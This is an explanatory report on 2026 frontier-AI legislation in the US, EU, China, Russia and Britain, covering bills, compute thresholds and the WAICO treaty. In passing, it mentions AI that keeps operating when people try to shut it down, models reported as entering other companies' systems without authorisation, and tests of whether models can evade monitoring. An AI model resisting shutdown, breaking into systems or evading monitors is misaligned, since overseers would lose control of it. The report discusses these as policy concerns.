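Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, spent September negotiating with two Republicans, Senate Majority Leader John Thune and Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz. The negotiators had not agreed on a text, though headlines sometimes refer to Klobuchar's "bill".

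US Senate negotiators' main idea was a *duty of care*, which would make developers take reasonable steps to prevent catastrophic harm. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reports that the commerce secretary could demand proof of those steps and send government auditors to test products. CNA's *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* reports that negotiators also wanted the government to be able to block the release of unsafe models, and that companies could challenge the decision in federal court.

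A duty of care adapts to new technology better than a list of required tests, but nobody had defined "reasonable" care. In older industries, courts can compare a company with its careful competitors. Frontier AI has only a few companies to compare, and during the talks the heads of several of them called for the industry to slow down.

Cruz described the aim more narrowly than Klobuchar, as addressing catastrophic risks "involving biological or nuclear threats", which are risks of misuse. Klobuchar spoke of the greatest risks posed by AI models, which could include loss of control, and wanted developers to test the models with government experts. Everett and Gold (2026) report in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled by 29 September. Trump had also suggested that existing powers were sufficient, so he might have vetoed even an agreed bill.

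### Banning superintelligence or self-improvement

Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat in the House, announced a bill on 3 September and unveiled it on 23 September. It would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*.

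Development of advanced AI would also pause until the new agency was running, had written safety rules and could review models. The agency would then monitor frontier systems for dangerous capabilities, supervise their removal and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence. MeriTalk reports that individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years, similar to the existing penalty for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A court could also dissolve a company that broke the ban.

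The difficulty is in how the bill defines superintelligence. A summary of the bill describes it as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists further criteria, including the ability to speed up AI research, enter secured systems without authorisation and keep operating when a person tries to shut the system down.

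Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has these traits. This is a serious problem if the bill is meant to ban only future AI. AI companies use their models for research every day, and Sanders cites incidents in which models entered other companies' systems. If one trait is enough, the ban could cover products that millions of people use. Sanders might accept that result, since he thinks development has already gone too far. In early December he told the Senate that it was "insane" to keep expanding a technology that many experts say people cannot control.

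Ro Khanna, a California Democrat who co-sponsors the Sanders–Casar bill, has also planned a narrower bill. It would ban AI that can improve itself and change its objectives without human input, until the government has safeguards in place. Auditors would work inside every frontier laboratory and report directly to a new agency, according to Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI*. Employees could face criminal charges for disabling kill switches, logs or containment systems, or for knowingly releasing an unauthorised model.

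Khanna distinguishes two risks that many politicians confuse. "There's a safety risk of loss of control, and then there's a misuse risk," he told CNBC. The practical problem is deciding what counts as self-improvement. Developers already use AI to write code and run experiments for the next model. A company could have a person approve each step and argue that the process still had human input. Applying the rule would then depend on whether that person understood the changes they approved.

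Johnson opposed the whole approach. He said he hoped any guardrails would be voluntary and that Congress was less qualified than the developers to understand the technology. That is a reasonable argument for hiring experts, such as Khanna's embedded auditors, but a less convincing one for leaving the decision to companies whose own leaders had asked for a slowdown.

George Whitesides, a California Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, have proposed a more modest bill. It would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a government science agency, track AI self-improvement but would not ban it. These measurements could eventually give legislators a workable definition of self-improvement for a stricter law.

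### Can Washington override the states?

No federal statute currently overrides the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois. In November 2025 Trump demanded one federal standard for AI, and a month later he signed an executive order seeking a national framework, but an executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself. *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026) argues that overriding state laws will require bipartisan compromise, even with all three branches of the federal government involved.

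The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would override state law on the most important subjects. States could not impose "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, independent audits or incident reports. Trahan's summary lists all three existing state frontier laws as targets, although the word "new" might suggest they would be spared. States could still enforce general laws, protect children and regulate how people use AI.

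Supporters of overriding state laws want companies to follow one set of rules. They argue that developers would otherwise have to file similar reports in different formats to several states, and that smaller developers might spend more on lawyers than on testing. Opponents reply that Congress moves slowly and could leave weak rules in place. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) called the June draft the best federal safety framework yet proposed, but judged it harmful overall because it overrode so many state laws. The AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, and the consumer group Public Citizen also criticised the override, according to *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026).

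On 19 November Trahan, one of the sponsors, published a revised outline that would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, making the federal rules a minimum. She had not yet released bill text, and it is unclear whether Obernolte will support the change. Lieu also wants a federal minimum and has rejected a federal maximum. Because California could still add its own requirements, companies would not get most of what they hoped to gain, and Republican support may depend on those gains.

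### Who controls Congress in January 2027?

Democrats won majorities in the House and Senate on 3 November 2026 and take control in January. Trump remains president and can veto the bills they pass.

AI played a part in the campaign, though it is hard to say how large. Crowell & Moring cite an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. The question combined the two subjects, so someone angry about electricity prices near a data centre would have given the same answer as someone afraid of superintelligence. Voters also passed more than 40 local and state measures restricting data centres.

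Senate Democrats have promised a comprehensive AI bill covering national security, workers and consumers. John Hickenlooper of Colorado wants a special committee on AI, mandatory outside evaluation of models and clear rules that hold companies accountable. Other senators have been cautious about the committee, which could take work away from committees they are about to lead. Ted Cruz opposes it but hopes the parties can find "common ground on addressing catastrophic risk", according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*.

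Maria Cantwell of Washington state, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, could become its chair. Her October plan calls for federal safety standards, continuous testing, independent audits before release and reports of any loss of control over AI agents, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. The plan closely resembles the FRONTIER Act, so the two chambers may start from similar texts.

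House Democrats chose Lieu as caucus chair, their fourth-highest post. He wants Congress to pass the Kill Switch Act before the new members arrive and is drafting another bill on testing, audits and disclosure. The new members include Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 53 as a state senator and wants federal safety standards with independent checks and fines.

Democrats still disagree about how strictly to regulate advanced AI. Sanders and Abdul El-Sayed, a senator-elect from Michigan, want to ban superintelligence, while most of the party's committee leaders talk about testing and disclosure. These measures have more Republican support and therefore a better chance of becoming law. Any bill not passed by 3 January will expire with the current Congress, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

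## How do the legislatures differ when set side by side?

Of these five jurisdictions, only the EU has a law for its whole territory that makes developers test their most capable models for serious risks. China relies mainly on ministry rules, the United States on state laws and Britain on voluntary cooperation, while Russia's general law imposes few duties.

| | China | Russia | EU | United States | United Kingdom |
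|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts AI bills | Mostly the State Council, following Party plans | Mostly the government | The Commission | Members of Congress and state legislators | Mostly ministers |
| What binds frontier developers today | Ministry rules on public services; ethics review | Almost nothing until March 2027, then duties for developers who seek state support | Duties to test models, reduce risks, report incidents and secure models | State laws, chiefly California's | No special duties |
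| Risks the rules name | Banned content, harm to users, influence on public opinion | Risks in particular industries, left to later decrees | "Systemic risk"; a voluntary code lists weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control | In California, mass casualties or $1 billion in damage, including from loss of control | None specific to frontier AI |
| Who can stop a model | The CAC can hold up a launch or suspend a service | No general power in the AI law; the government can exclude foreign models from some uses | The Commission can take a model off the market | No one under a frontier AI statute, but the White House has intervened | No one under a frontier AI statute |
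| What lawmakers can investigate | How agencies enforce laws, mostly in private | Ministers, through hearings and questions | How the Commission and member states apply EU law | Companies and agencies, with power to compel testimony | Ministers and companies, through select committees |
| How long passage takes | Usually 5 to 10 months | 13 days for the AI law | Almost 35 months for the AI Act | Under 9 months for California's SB 53; no federal frontier law | No government frontier bill yet |

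Statutes are a poor guide to who stops a model. The European Commission has the clearest legal power to do so, but Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that its evaluation unit had only 36 staff just before that power took effect. No American statute on frontier AI gives an official the same power, but the White House has used a similar one. In May 2026, the newsletter writer thezvi reported in *AI #167* that the White House wanted to see new models before release and had blocked wider access to Anthropic's Mythos. He doubted that this was legal.

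Congress probably has the strongest investigative powers of the five legislatures, because it can compel private companies to testify. Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026* counted 102 witnesses at congressional hearings on AI in 2025, up from 5 in 2017. Industry supplied 37% of the witnesses in the current Congress, more than any other group, so members hear a lot from the companies they might regulate. Members also can't force a witness to give useful answers. When Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, testified in December 2026, he mostly said that he did not know or recall, according to accounts relayed by thezvi in *AI #197*.

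### Thirteen days and thirty-five months

Russia's AI bill took 13 days from its introduction to the Duma's final vote on 8 July 2026. The closest comparable period for the EU's AI Act was 1,057 days, from the Commission's proposal on 21 April 2021 to the European Parliament's vote on 13 March 2024. The Council approved the Act that May.

The 13-day figure excludes most of the work on the Russian law, which took 112 days from the digital ministry's first draft to the final vote. The EU text is also much longer, with 113 articles to Russia's 13. But 112 days is still about a tenth of the time the EU took, and EU legislators spent much of that time on amendments that outsiders could read.

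The EU can move faster when a deadline is close. The Commission proposed its amendments to the AI Act on 19 November 2025, and Parliament adopted them about seven months later, on 16 June 2026, according to Mondaq's *The AI Digital Omnibus*. Some of the rules for high-risk AI were due to start that August.

Chinese bills vary widely in how long they take to pass. NPC Observer's *How Long Did It Take the 13th NPC to Pass a Law?* (2023) examined the 110 bills that passed between 2018 and 2023. Those with two reviews took 4.6 months on average, about half as long as those with three. The Hong Kong National Security Law took 12 days, one fewer than Russia's AI law, while a revision of the Securities Law took 56 months because the 2015 stock market crash interrupted it. In an earlier term, changes to the Budget Law took 32 months, delayed by a fight between the finance ministry and the central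 bank. All these figures start from the first review, so a figure for China's AI law would leave out the years already spent preparing it.

Most AI bills in Congress never pass. Members proposed 221 AI-related bills in 2024 and passed four, according to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025). California took almost 20 months to enact SB 53, counting from the introduction of an earlier, stricter bill that required safety testing before release. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill on 29 September 2024 and signed SB 53 exactly a year later, less than nine months after SB 53 was introduced.

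### The thresholds in numbers

Russia's law covers general-purpose models with at least one billion parameters, while the EU and California use training compute. A standard approximation makes them comparable:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, and training takes about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. A common rule of thumb is to train on 20 tokens per parameter, so a model that just meets Russia's size condition would use 20 billion tokens:

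6 × 10⁹ × (2 × 10¹⁰) = 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations

The last column below assumes a modern AI chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second.

| Example or threshold | Operations | Multiple of the Russian example | Time on one chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-billion-parameter model | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 1 | 3.5 days |
| EU systemic-risk threshold | 10²⁵ | About 83,000 | About 790 years |
| California's frontier threshold | 10²⁶ | About 830,000 | About 7,900 years |

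A student could therefore train a model large enough for Russia's law, while reaching the EU's threshold would take 10,000 chips about a month. Developers often train small models on far more data than the rule of thumb suggests, but even with 15 trillion tokens, the same model would use 9 × 10²² operations, about 1/110 of the EU's threshold. At 20 tokens per parameter, a model would need about 290 billion parameters to reach the EU's threshold and about 910 billion to reach California's.

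Russia's threshold is closer to the one for the EU's lower category, general-purpose models. The AI Act's preamble also mentions a billion parameters as a sign that a model is general, and Commission guidelines from 2025 suggest 10²³ operations as a rough test. So the definitions differ less than they appear to in the table. The legal duties differ more. A company that offers such a model in the EU has documentation and copyright duties, while in Russia it has almost no duties under the AI law unless it seeks sovereign or national status.

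The wide definition suits the law's purpose. According to Interfax's summary, the explanatory note lists the law's aims as faster development, technological independence, security and more efficient public administration. A government that wants to support domestic developers needs a category that includes small ones, and also small foreign models if it plans to replace them in state systems. The EU and California use their high thresholds to select a few companies for expensive safety duties, so a threshold of a billion parameters would be too low for them.

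Other Russian laws can matter more to a company that uses a foreign model. Sending personal data to the model may count as a transfer abroad, which the company must report to Roskomnadzor, the communications regulator. Thotahewage and Tarasenko advise clients not to upload such data to AI systems. The reporting requirement protects privacy and may push companies towards domestic models, but it does not address what a model can do.

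### What if the best models use less compute?

Compute thresholds worked best when developers improved models mainly through pretraining, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. Caputo (2025) points out that regulators could then track scarce chips and energy, and roughly predict what the next model could do.

On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training. Many used far fewer, according to ITHome's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* ("Anthropic Responds to OpenAI's 'AI Speed Limit' Proposal").

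California's SB 53 requires a report on each new frontier model, which it defines as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so most of the year's Claude releases would fall outside that requirement. Anthropic would still have duties as a company if any of its models had crossed the threshold. The FRONTIER Act in Congress uses the same figure, so it would have the same gap. The EU's threshold is ten times lower and should cover more of these models, and the Commission can add a dangerous model that falls below it.

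Kaplan was replying to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who had proposed that companies agree on a limit for pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. This limit would also miss a lot, according to Kaplan's data. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss, 0.904 and 0.902, but scored 127 and 149 on Anthropic's version of a general capability index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, 0.876, but scored only 137, so a limit on loss would have restricted it before the more capable o3. Most of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a stage after pretraining that rewards a model for solving problems.

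Kaplan was criticising a competitor's proposal, and the scores come from Anthropic's own index. But Epoch AI, a research group, also finds that better software lets developers reach the same capability with less compute. If the compute needed for a given capability fell by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today could be matched in two years with just over 10²⁵. California's threshold would not cover the new model, and the EU's would only just cover it.

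European officials have been arguing about the opposite problem, that the threshold covers too many models. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that tens of models would soon cross the EU's threshold, which dates from 2023, and that the Commission had not committed to updating it. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, according to MLex. Both complaints can be right, because more ordinary models cross a fixed threshold as chips get cheaper, while better methods keep some dangerous models below it.

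The Commission can change its compute threshold without a new law, while California's legislature has to pass an amendment. But a better threshold would only postpone the problem. Kaplan prefers to combine tests of finished models, including tests of whether they can evade monitoring, with outside auditors inside companies and a delay before developers use a new model to build its successor. Legislators could keep a compute threshold as an easy first filter and use test results to bring in models below it.

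### Counting laws and speeches

Stanford HAI's two latest counts of national AI laws disagree sharply about China and Russia.

| Country | Laws passed 2016–24, in the 2025 edition | Laws passed 2016–25, in the 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 27 | 25 |
| Russia | 20 | 5 |
| United Kingdom | 10 | 6 |
| China | 4 | 1 |

Russia's count of AI laws fell by fifteen between the 2025 and 2026 editions of Stanford HAI's AI Index because the counting method changed, not because Russia repealed fifteen laws. The 2025 AI Index counted every law in 116 countries and territories that contained the phrase "artificial intelligence", including laws on other subjects, such as a French law on media regulation that mentions AI as a tool for detecting piracy. The 2026 edition uses records from Digital Policy Alert, a policy database, and covers only the G20 countries. Stanford HAI warns that one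 major law can matter more than dozens of narrow ones.

Neither edition has an entry for the EU, so the AI Act isn't counted in any country's total. The American figures leave out state laws, of which there were 150 in 2025 alone, including SB 53. The Chinese figures leave out departmental rules, which impose most of China's AI duties. The data end before Russia passed its framework law.

Russia's legislature passes far more laws than China's. The last Duma adopted 2,980 in five years, while the NPC and its Standing Committee passed 110 bills between 2018 and 2023. On the older count, Russia had five times as many AI laws as China but passed roughly 27 times as many laws overall. AI laws may therefore have made up a larger share of all laws in China.

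Counts of speeches are even less reliable for this comparison. The 2025 edition found 1,889 mentions of AI in the legislative proceedings of 75 countries and territories in 2024, up 21.3% from 2023, counting several mentions in one session as one. Spain had the most that year, with 314, and Britain had 710 in total since 2016. The 2026 edition does not repeat the count.

For China, the researchers could search only one document a year, the premier's report to the NPC, because the full proceedings are not public. China's count for 2016–24 therefore could not exceed about nine, however often deputies discussed AI. The premier heads the State Council, so the figure doesn't measure deputies' interest. It leaves out everything Standing Committee members discuss in small groups, as well as the 2023 proposal for an AI law, which NPC Observer's *January 2024* (2024) lists among that year's legislative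 proposals.

Russia publishes transcripts of the Duma's plenary sessions, so references to AI can be counted, but the count is misleading because deputies gave their best-known warnings about losing control of AI in interviews, online posts and a committee round table. In Stanford HAI's data, countries that discuss AI more generally pass more laws on it, but Russia has passed many laws with little discussion. That would fit a parliament that approves texts written by ministries. It may also result from the keyword search, since Russia's total fell to five under the newer method.

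Counts of AI mentions can differ even for the same document. In DigiChina's forum, Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, a think tank, counted 52 mentions in China's new five-year plan, while AI Safety in China counted 30. They may have searched for different terms or used different versions of the plan.

### Does the political system explain the differences?

China and Russia resemble each other, and differ from the democracies, in some ways. Both want AI to follow official values, settle most disputes before the vote, and can pass a law in under two weeks when leaders want one. Angela Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, argues in a DigiChina forum that China's hierarchy can quickly align laws, permits and local trials once leaders call a sector strategic. Robotaxis run in more than 20 Chinese cities, while only six American cities have allowed commercial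 services.

A country's political system explains secrecy, speed and ideological content fairly well, but not how strictly the country regulates developers. In China, a company needs a security assessment and the CAC's acceptance before it offers a general chatbot, while a Russian company can launch one with hardly any duties under the AI law. Democracies differ just as much. Japan's 2025 law mainly promotes AI research and use, under a strategy headquarters led by the prime minister, so short laws that support industry aren't limited to authoritarian countries.

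### Does distance from the AI frontier explain them?

Being close to the frontier gives legislators more to regulate but also more to lose by regulating, so it could explain almost any outcome unless one looks at particular cases. The explanation is most useful for China and Russia. According to Epoch AI data used by Stanford HAI, the United States and China produce the most AI models, followed by Britain, France and Canada, with Russia further down. Russian legislators were trying to build up an industry, which explains the subsidies, the copyright exception and the permission to build on foreign open-source models. China already had many domestic AI services for the public, so its regulators had something to supervise.

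The EU also has more bargaining power than Russia over OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies want European customers, and the EU can make testing their models a condition of selling there. Neither officially offers its models in Russia, so a Russian testing requirement would have little effect.

There is also some evidence that having AI companies to protect makes governments more lenient. France and Germany, which asked for a higher EU threshold, both have AI developers. Chorzempa finds that China and the United States have very similar plans for AI despite their political differences. Both plans treat AI as a strategic contest, aim for faster progress and favour open-source models despite the safety risks. They differ most on how large a role the state should play.

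But distance from the leaders in AI can't explain the contrast between the EU and Russia. Both are behind, yet among jurisdictions with a general AI law, the EU has the strictest statutory duties and Russia has the lightest. Proximity doesn't always prevent regulation either, since California regulates AI even though several of the leading companies are based there.

### Or do governments regulate AI as they regulate everything else?

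This explanation fits the EU and the United States best, because they differed in the same way before frontier AI existed. The EU adopted a general data protection regulation in 2016. Congress has never passed an equivalent, and California wrote its own privacy law in 2018. The Commission proposed the AI Act 19 months before ChatGPT appeared, so Europe's weak position in the chatbot market can't have been the original reason for it. That position may have influenced the later rules on general-purpose models, though.

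China's rules also follow a familiar pattern. Zhang points to the five-year plan's call for "trigger-based regulation", in which officials let a technology develop and step in when a concrete risk appears. China's separate rules on recommendation systems, deepfakes, chatbots and AI companions fit this approach. Russia's law likewise has the usual form of a framework followed by decrees.

Habit only partly explains these differences, though. China passed a general privacy law in 2021 after years of scattered rules, so its usual approach does not rule out a general AI law. American policy has also changed faster than habits usually do. In 2025 the Trump administration cancelled a requirement for developers to share safety test results, and by May 2026 it wanted to inspect models before release. That reversal is more likely due to the models' growing abilities than to any American regulatory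 tradition.

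## Can these legislatures help or hinder international agreement on AI?

The US Senate is the legislature most likely to stop a binding AI treaty, because 34 of its 100 members can block one. China's and Russia's parliaments would almost certainly approve anything their leaders had signed. But every legislature would still matter, because a treaty would also need domestic laws that make companies follow its terms. In 2026 governments made most of their international decisions on AI without asking a legislature.

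### Who votes on a treaty?

After signing a treaty, a government usually still has to ratify it, which means formally accepting it as binding. Each country has its own rules on who must approve ratification.

| | Who votes | What it takes | How the executive can avoid the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | NPC Standing Committee | Majority of all members | The State Council approves less important agreements itself |
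| Russia | Duma, then Federation Council | Majority of all members in each house | The government or president accepts agreements that the law doesn't reserve for parliament |
| United States | Senate | Two thirds of the senators present | The president makes an executive agreement |
| EU | European Parliament, as well as the Council | Majority of votes cast in Parliament | The Commission and ministers settle for a non-binding declaration |
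| United Kingdom | No vote required | The Commons can repeatedly delay ratification | Not needed |

Russia ratifies a treaty by passing a federal law. The Federation Council has to consider such a law, whereas laws on most other subjects count as approved if it does not consider them. Parliament must vote on treaties that change federal law or concern disarmament and international security. It votes on joining an international organisation only if the organisation would take over some of Russia's powers or could make decisions that bind Russia.

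The Senate used its power on a comparable subject in 1999, when it rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty by 51 votes to 48. Presidents therefore make most international agreements without the Senate, as executive agreements, which the next president can usually cancel easily. The European Parliament can't amend a treaty, but it can refuse consent, as it did in 2012 when it voted 478 to 39 against an anti-counterfeiting agreement that the EU and 22 of its member states had already signed.

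An AI treaty may require changes to domestic rules as well as ratification. Suppose a treaty required each country to tell the others whenever a developer lost control of an AI system. China and Russia could ratify it within weeks, but Russia's AI law doesn't make companies report incidents, and China's guidance on AI emergencies doesn't cover loss of control. California requires reports, but to a state office. The EU's AI Office also receives them, though it would need permission to pass on confidential details. Even after ratification, the parties could have little to tell one another until their legislators or ministries change these rules.

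Congress can also prevent cooperation that needs no treaty. Since 2011 it has barred NASA from spending money on bilateral work with China except under special conditions. A similar restriction on the agencies that test AI models could stop American and Chinese experts from comparing methods, even if both presidents wanted them to.

### What WAICO would do

The main new treaty on AI is the founding agreement of WAICO, which Premier Li Qiang proposed on 26 July 2025 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. China's state broadcaster, CGTN (2026), presents the organisation as a response to developing countries that want to close the gap in access to AI.

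Twenty-nine states signed the agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed for China, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended and told the conference the next day that "every nation needs a seat at the table", as KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports.

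The international lawyer Konstantinos Magliveras has gone through the agreement article by article. According to Magliveras (2026), it has four purposes: to make human-centred AI available to all, to create fair conditions for developing it, to widen access, and to address AI's risks together. WAICO may deal only with civilian AI. Its functions include:

- matching countries that need AI technology with countries that can supply it
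- training people and supporting joint research
- coordinating national strategies, rules and technical standards
- encouraging open-source development
- supporting the UN's work on AI governance

None of these functions involves testing a model, inspecting a laboratory or stopping a training run. A member worried about loss of control could raise it under the fourth purpose, and WAICO could write a technical standard on it, but it would depend on its members to apply the standard. The civilian limit also excludes military AI, where a mistake could be especially dangerous.

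A Council of all the members makes the decisions, and a Secretariat in Shanghai carries them out. The Council needs two thirds of its members present and is supposed to decide by consensus. If it can't, two thirds of those present and voting are enough. With 38 members, 26 would have to attend, and 18 of them, less than half the membership, could carry a decision.

Magliveras worries that a very small group could take control, and calculates that 13 votes would be enough with 29 members, and one vote with three. If everyone present votes, the correct minimums are 14 and two, but abstentions could lower them, so the worry is reasonable. The risk matters because the agreement takes effect after only three ratifications.

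Members pay annual contributions on a scale taken from the Universal Postal Union. WAICO can also take money from other governments, companies and individuals if the Council approves and the money doesn't distort its aims. A member can leave after a year's notice. These rules give China no formal veto, but China is the host, keeps the treaty records and has by far the strongest AI industry of any signatory, so it will probably have more influence than its one vote gives it.

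### Who has joined?

Eight more countries signed two weeks after the ceremony. Dominica signed on 30 July, and Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia and Tanzania on 31 July, according to the Russian state news agency Sputnik (2026). By November there were 38 signatories.

*After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), by SESEC, a European project that tracks Chinese standards, lists the first 37 countries. Sixteen are in Asia, counting Russia, thirteen in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe (Belarus, Serbia and Georgia). The United States, Britain and all EU member states are missing. India, Egypt and the United Arab Emirates are also missing, although they belong to the BRICS group of large developing economies with China and Russia.

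WAICO therefore does not include the countries where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are based. China is the only signatory with developers close to the frontier, so a WAICO rule for frontier models would mainly affect Chinese companies. The organisation could have more influence over how countries buy and use AI. If thirty governments wrote the same safety standard into their purchasing rules, foreign developers that wanted to sell to them would have to meet it.

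SESEC leaves open whether WAICO will produce real pluralism or lead its members to adopt Chinese standards. Both could happen, since a poor country may benefit from training and cheap models while becoming dependent on the supplier. Caixin Global (2026) links WAICO to growing technological rivalry and notes that it operates outside the UN system.

### China held a vote and Russia issued a decree

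The NPC Standing Committee ratified the agreement on 6 November 2026, 113 days after China signed it. The decision, published in Beijing Daily (2026), is a single sentence without reservations. Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reports that the same closing meeting adopted three new laws, revised the Water Law and amended 15 other laws. Xinhua gives no vote count for the agreement and quotes no member on it.

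China was the first of the 38 signatories to approve the agreement, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). The vote formally started the project, but it is poor evidence that legislators had examined AI risk, because the agreement doesn't require China to change its laws and the country's leadership had proposed it.

Russia has joined too, without a parliamentary vote. President Putin backed the Chinese plan in talks with Xi Jinping in February 2026, Interfax reports. The parliament's newspaper, Parlamentskaya Gazeta (2026), reported that the government's order approving the signature was published on 17 July, a day after the ceremony. In November Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin signed a decree accepting the agreement and told the Foreign Ministry to notify China, according to Vesti.ru.

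Parliament would have had to ratify the agreement if it let WAICO make decisions that bind Russia, so the use of a decree suggests that the Russian government doesn't expect such decisions. Magliveras thinks that WAICO could one day issue binding principles. If it tried, Russia's participation might need the Duma's approval.

Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Grigorenko gave a more commercial reason for joining. He told reporters through his office that membership would help promote Russian technology in foreign markets, and that Russia was one of the few countries with its own large language models.

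The agreement may not be in force. Klerk dates both the agreement and the Russian decree to 26 November, and may have confused the two. China and Russia supply two of the three approvals needed, so the agreement's status depends on whether a third country had completed its own procedure by then.

### The Western treaty is no stricter on frontier AI

Western governments have their own AI treaty, the Council of Europe's *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation separate from the EU, and countries outside Europe can join the convention. The convention covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and requires governments to ensure, for example, that people can challenge a decision an AI system helped to make about them.

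By August 2026 fewer than half of the eligible states had signed the convention and none had ratified it, according to Magliveras. It needs five ratifications. China's much faster approval of WAICO is partly due to its political system, but the two treaties also differ in what they require of members. Joining the convention may require a country to create new rights and ways to enforce them, while WAICO members mainly agree to attend meetings, cooperate and pay their share.

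Neither treaty would do much about a dangerous model inside a laboratory. The convention leaves out national defence and most research on systems not yet in use. The EU's AI Act and China's generative AI rules have similar gaps, so governments' international agreements have thus far had the same weakness as their domestic laws.

### What do parliaments tell one another?

Parliaments also deal with one another directly. On 26 October 2026 the Duma's speaker, Volodin, addressed the 12th BRICS Parliamentary Forum in New Delhi and proposed a council of AI specialists from the member countries. According to the State Duma, he said the council would let them exchange "the best legislative practices". He asked the other delegations to support the proposal, but it is unclear whether they did.

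The Russian delegation's remarks show how broad the council's agenda could become. Sergei Boyarsky, who chairs the Duma's information policy committee, thought all BRICS countries faced the same challenge of stopping AI from replacing critical thinking and creativity in young people. He also wanted to tell the other delegations about the rule that ties Russia's sovereign and national models to traditional values, so that they might consider a similar one.

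Sidyakin's warning about AI agents came closest to addressing catastrophic risk, but he made it to journalists on the sidelines of the forum. According to Interfax, the forum's theme was the role of parliaments in "human-centred development", which can include almost anything. An expert council could make the discussion more specific if it had to produce something definite, such as a common form for reporting accidents with AI agents.

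The Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU), the world organisation of national parliaments, has a much wider membership. In October 2024 its assembly adopted a resolution on AI's effects on democracy, human rights and the rule of law. The resolution's subject is close to that of the Council of Europe's convention, and loss of control is at most a side issue. Both the NPC and Russia's Federal Assembly belong to the IPU, but the US Congress does not, so the IPU can't bring together the lawmakers of the two countries with the most advanced AI.

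Russia also works with its neighbours through the Interparliamentary Assembly of the Commonwealth of Independent States, an association of former Soviet republics. In 2025 the assembly adopted a model law on AI technologies, which each parliament can copy, change or ignore. A model law can spread common legal terms among countries with similar legal traditions, which helps companies that work in several of them. The assembly's model law is a weak basis for controlling frontier AI, since neither China nor the United States takes part and the members have few frontier developers to regulate.

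### Washington and Beijing

An agreement on frontier AI would depend mainly on the United States and China, and legislators have called for one. In early September 2026 Chris Van Hollen, a Democratic senator from Maryland, said the two governments should hold emergency talks before President Trump met Xi later that month. World Journal (2026), a Chinese-language newspaper in the United States, reports that he wanted them to set up safety measures and a way to test AI. It is unclear whether the two leaders agreed to any such measures.

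Public statements that month were not encouraging. CNews reports that at a meeting of the UN Security Council, the American representative opposed global governance of AI and "shifting responsibility to international organisations". China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for restrictions and close cooperation, and accused some major powers of trying to keep their lead through monopoly and "digital hegemony". CNews also quotes Trump telling the UN that the United States was well ahead of China in AI and intended to stay ahead.

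The disagreement may be smaller than it seems. The United States objected to international bodies, which still allows a direct arrangement with Beijing. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. No legislature had to approve their statement. The commitment was narrow and easy for both sides, but it dealt with a catastrophic risk more directly than anything in the WAICO agreement.

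Wang Yi continued to promote international rules in October, at a forum in Xiong'an, a new city near Beijing. According to an EconoTimes headline, he called for stronger governance of the deep sea, the polar regions and outer space. The forum also discussed oversight of AI. AI is therefore among the areas where China wants more international rules, but American negotiators can't tell from this which limits Beijing would accept on its own developers.

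At home, Trump also chose an arrangement that needed no vote: a one-page accord he signed with six technology companies on 29 September. Mondaq's *Trump’s AI Accord* describes four layers of checks: controls on models during training and use, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the company's board. The accord covers cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems. Trump called it "morally binding", but no agency enforces it and it carries no penalties.

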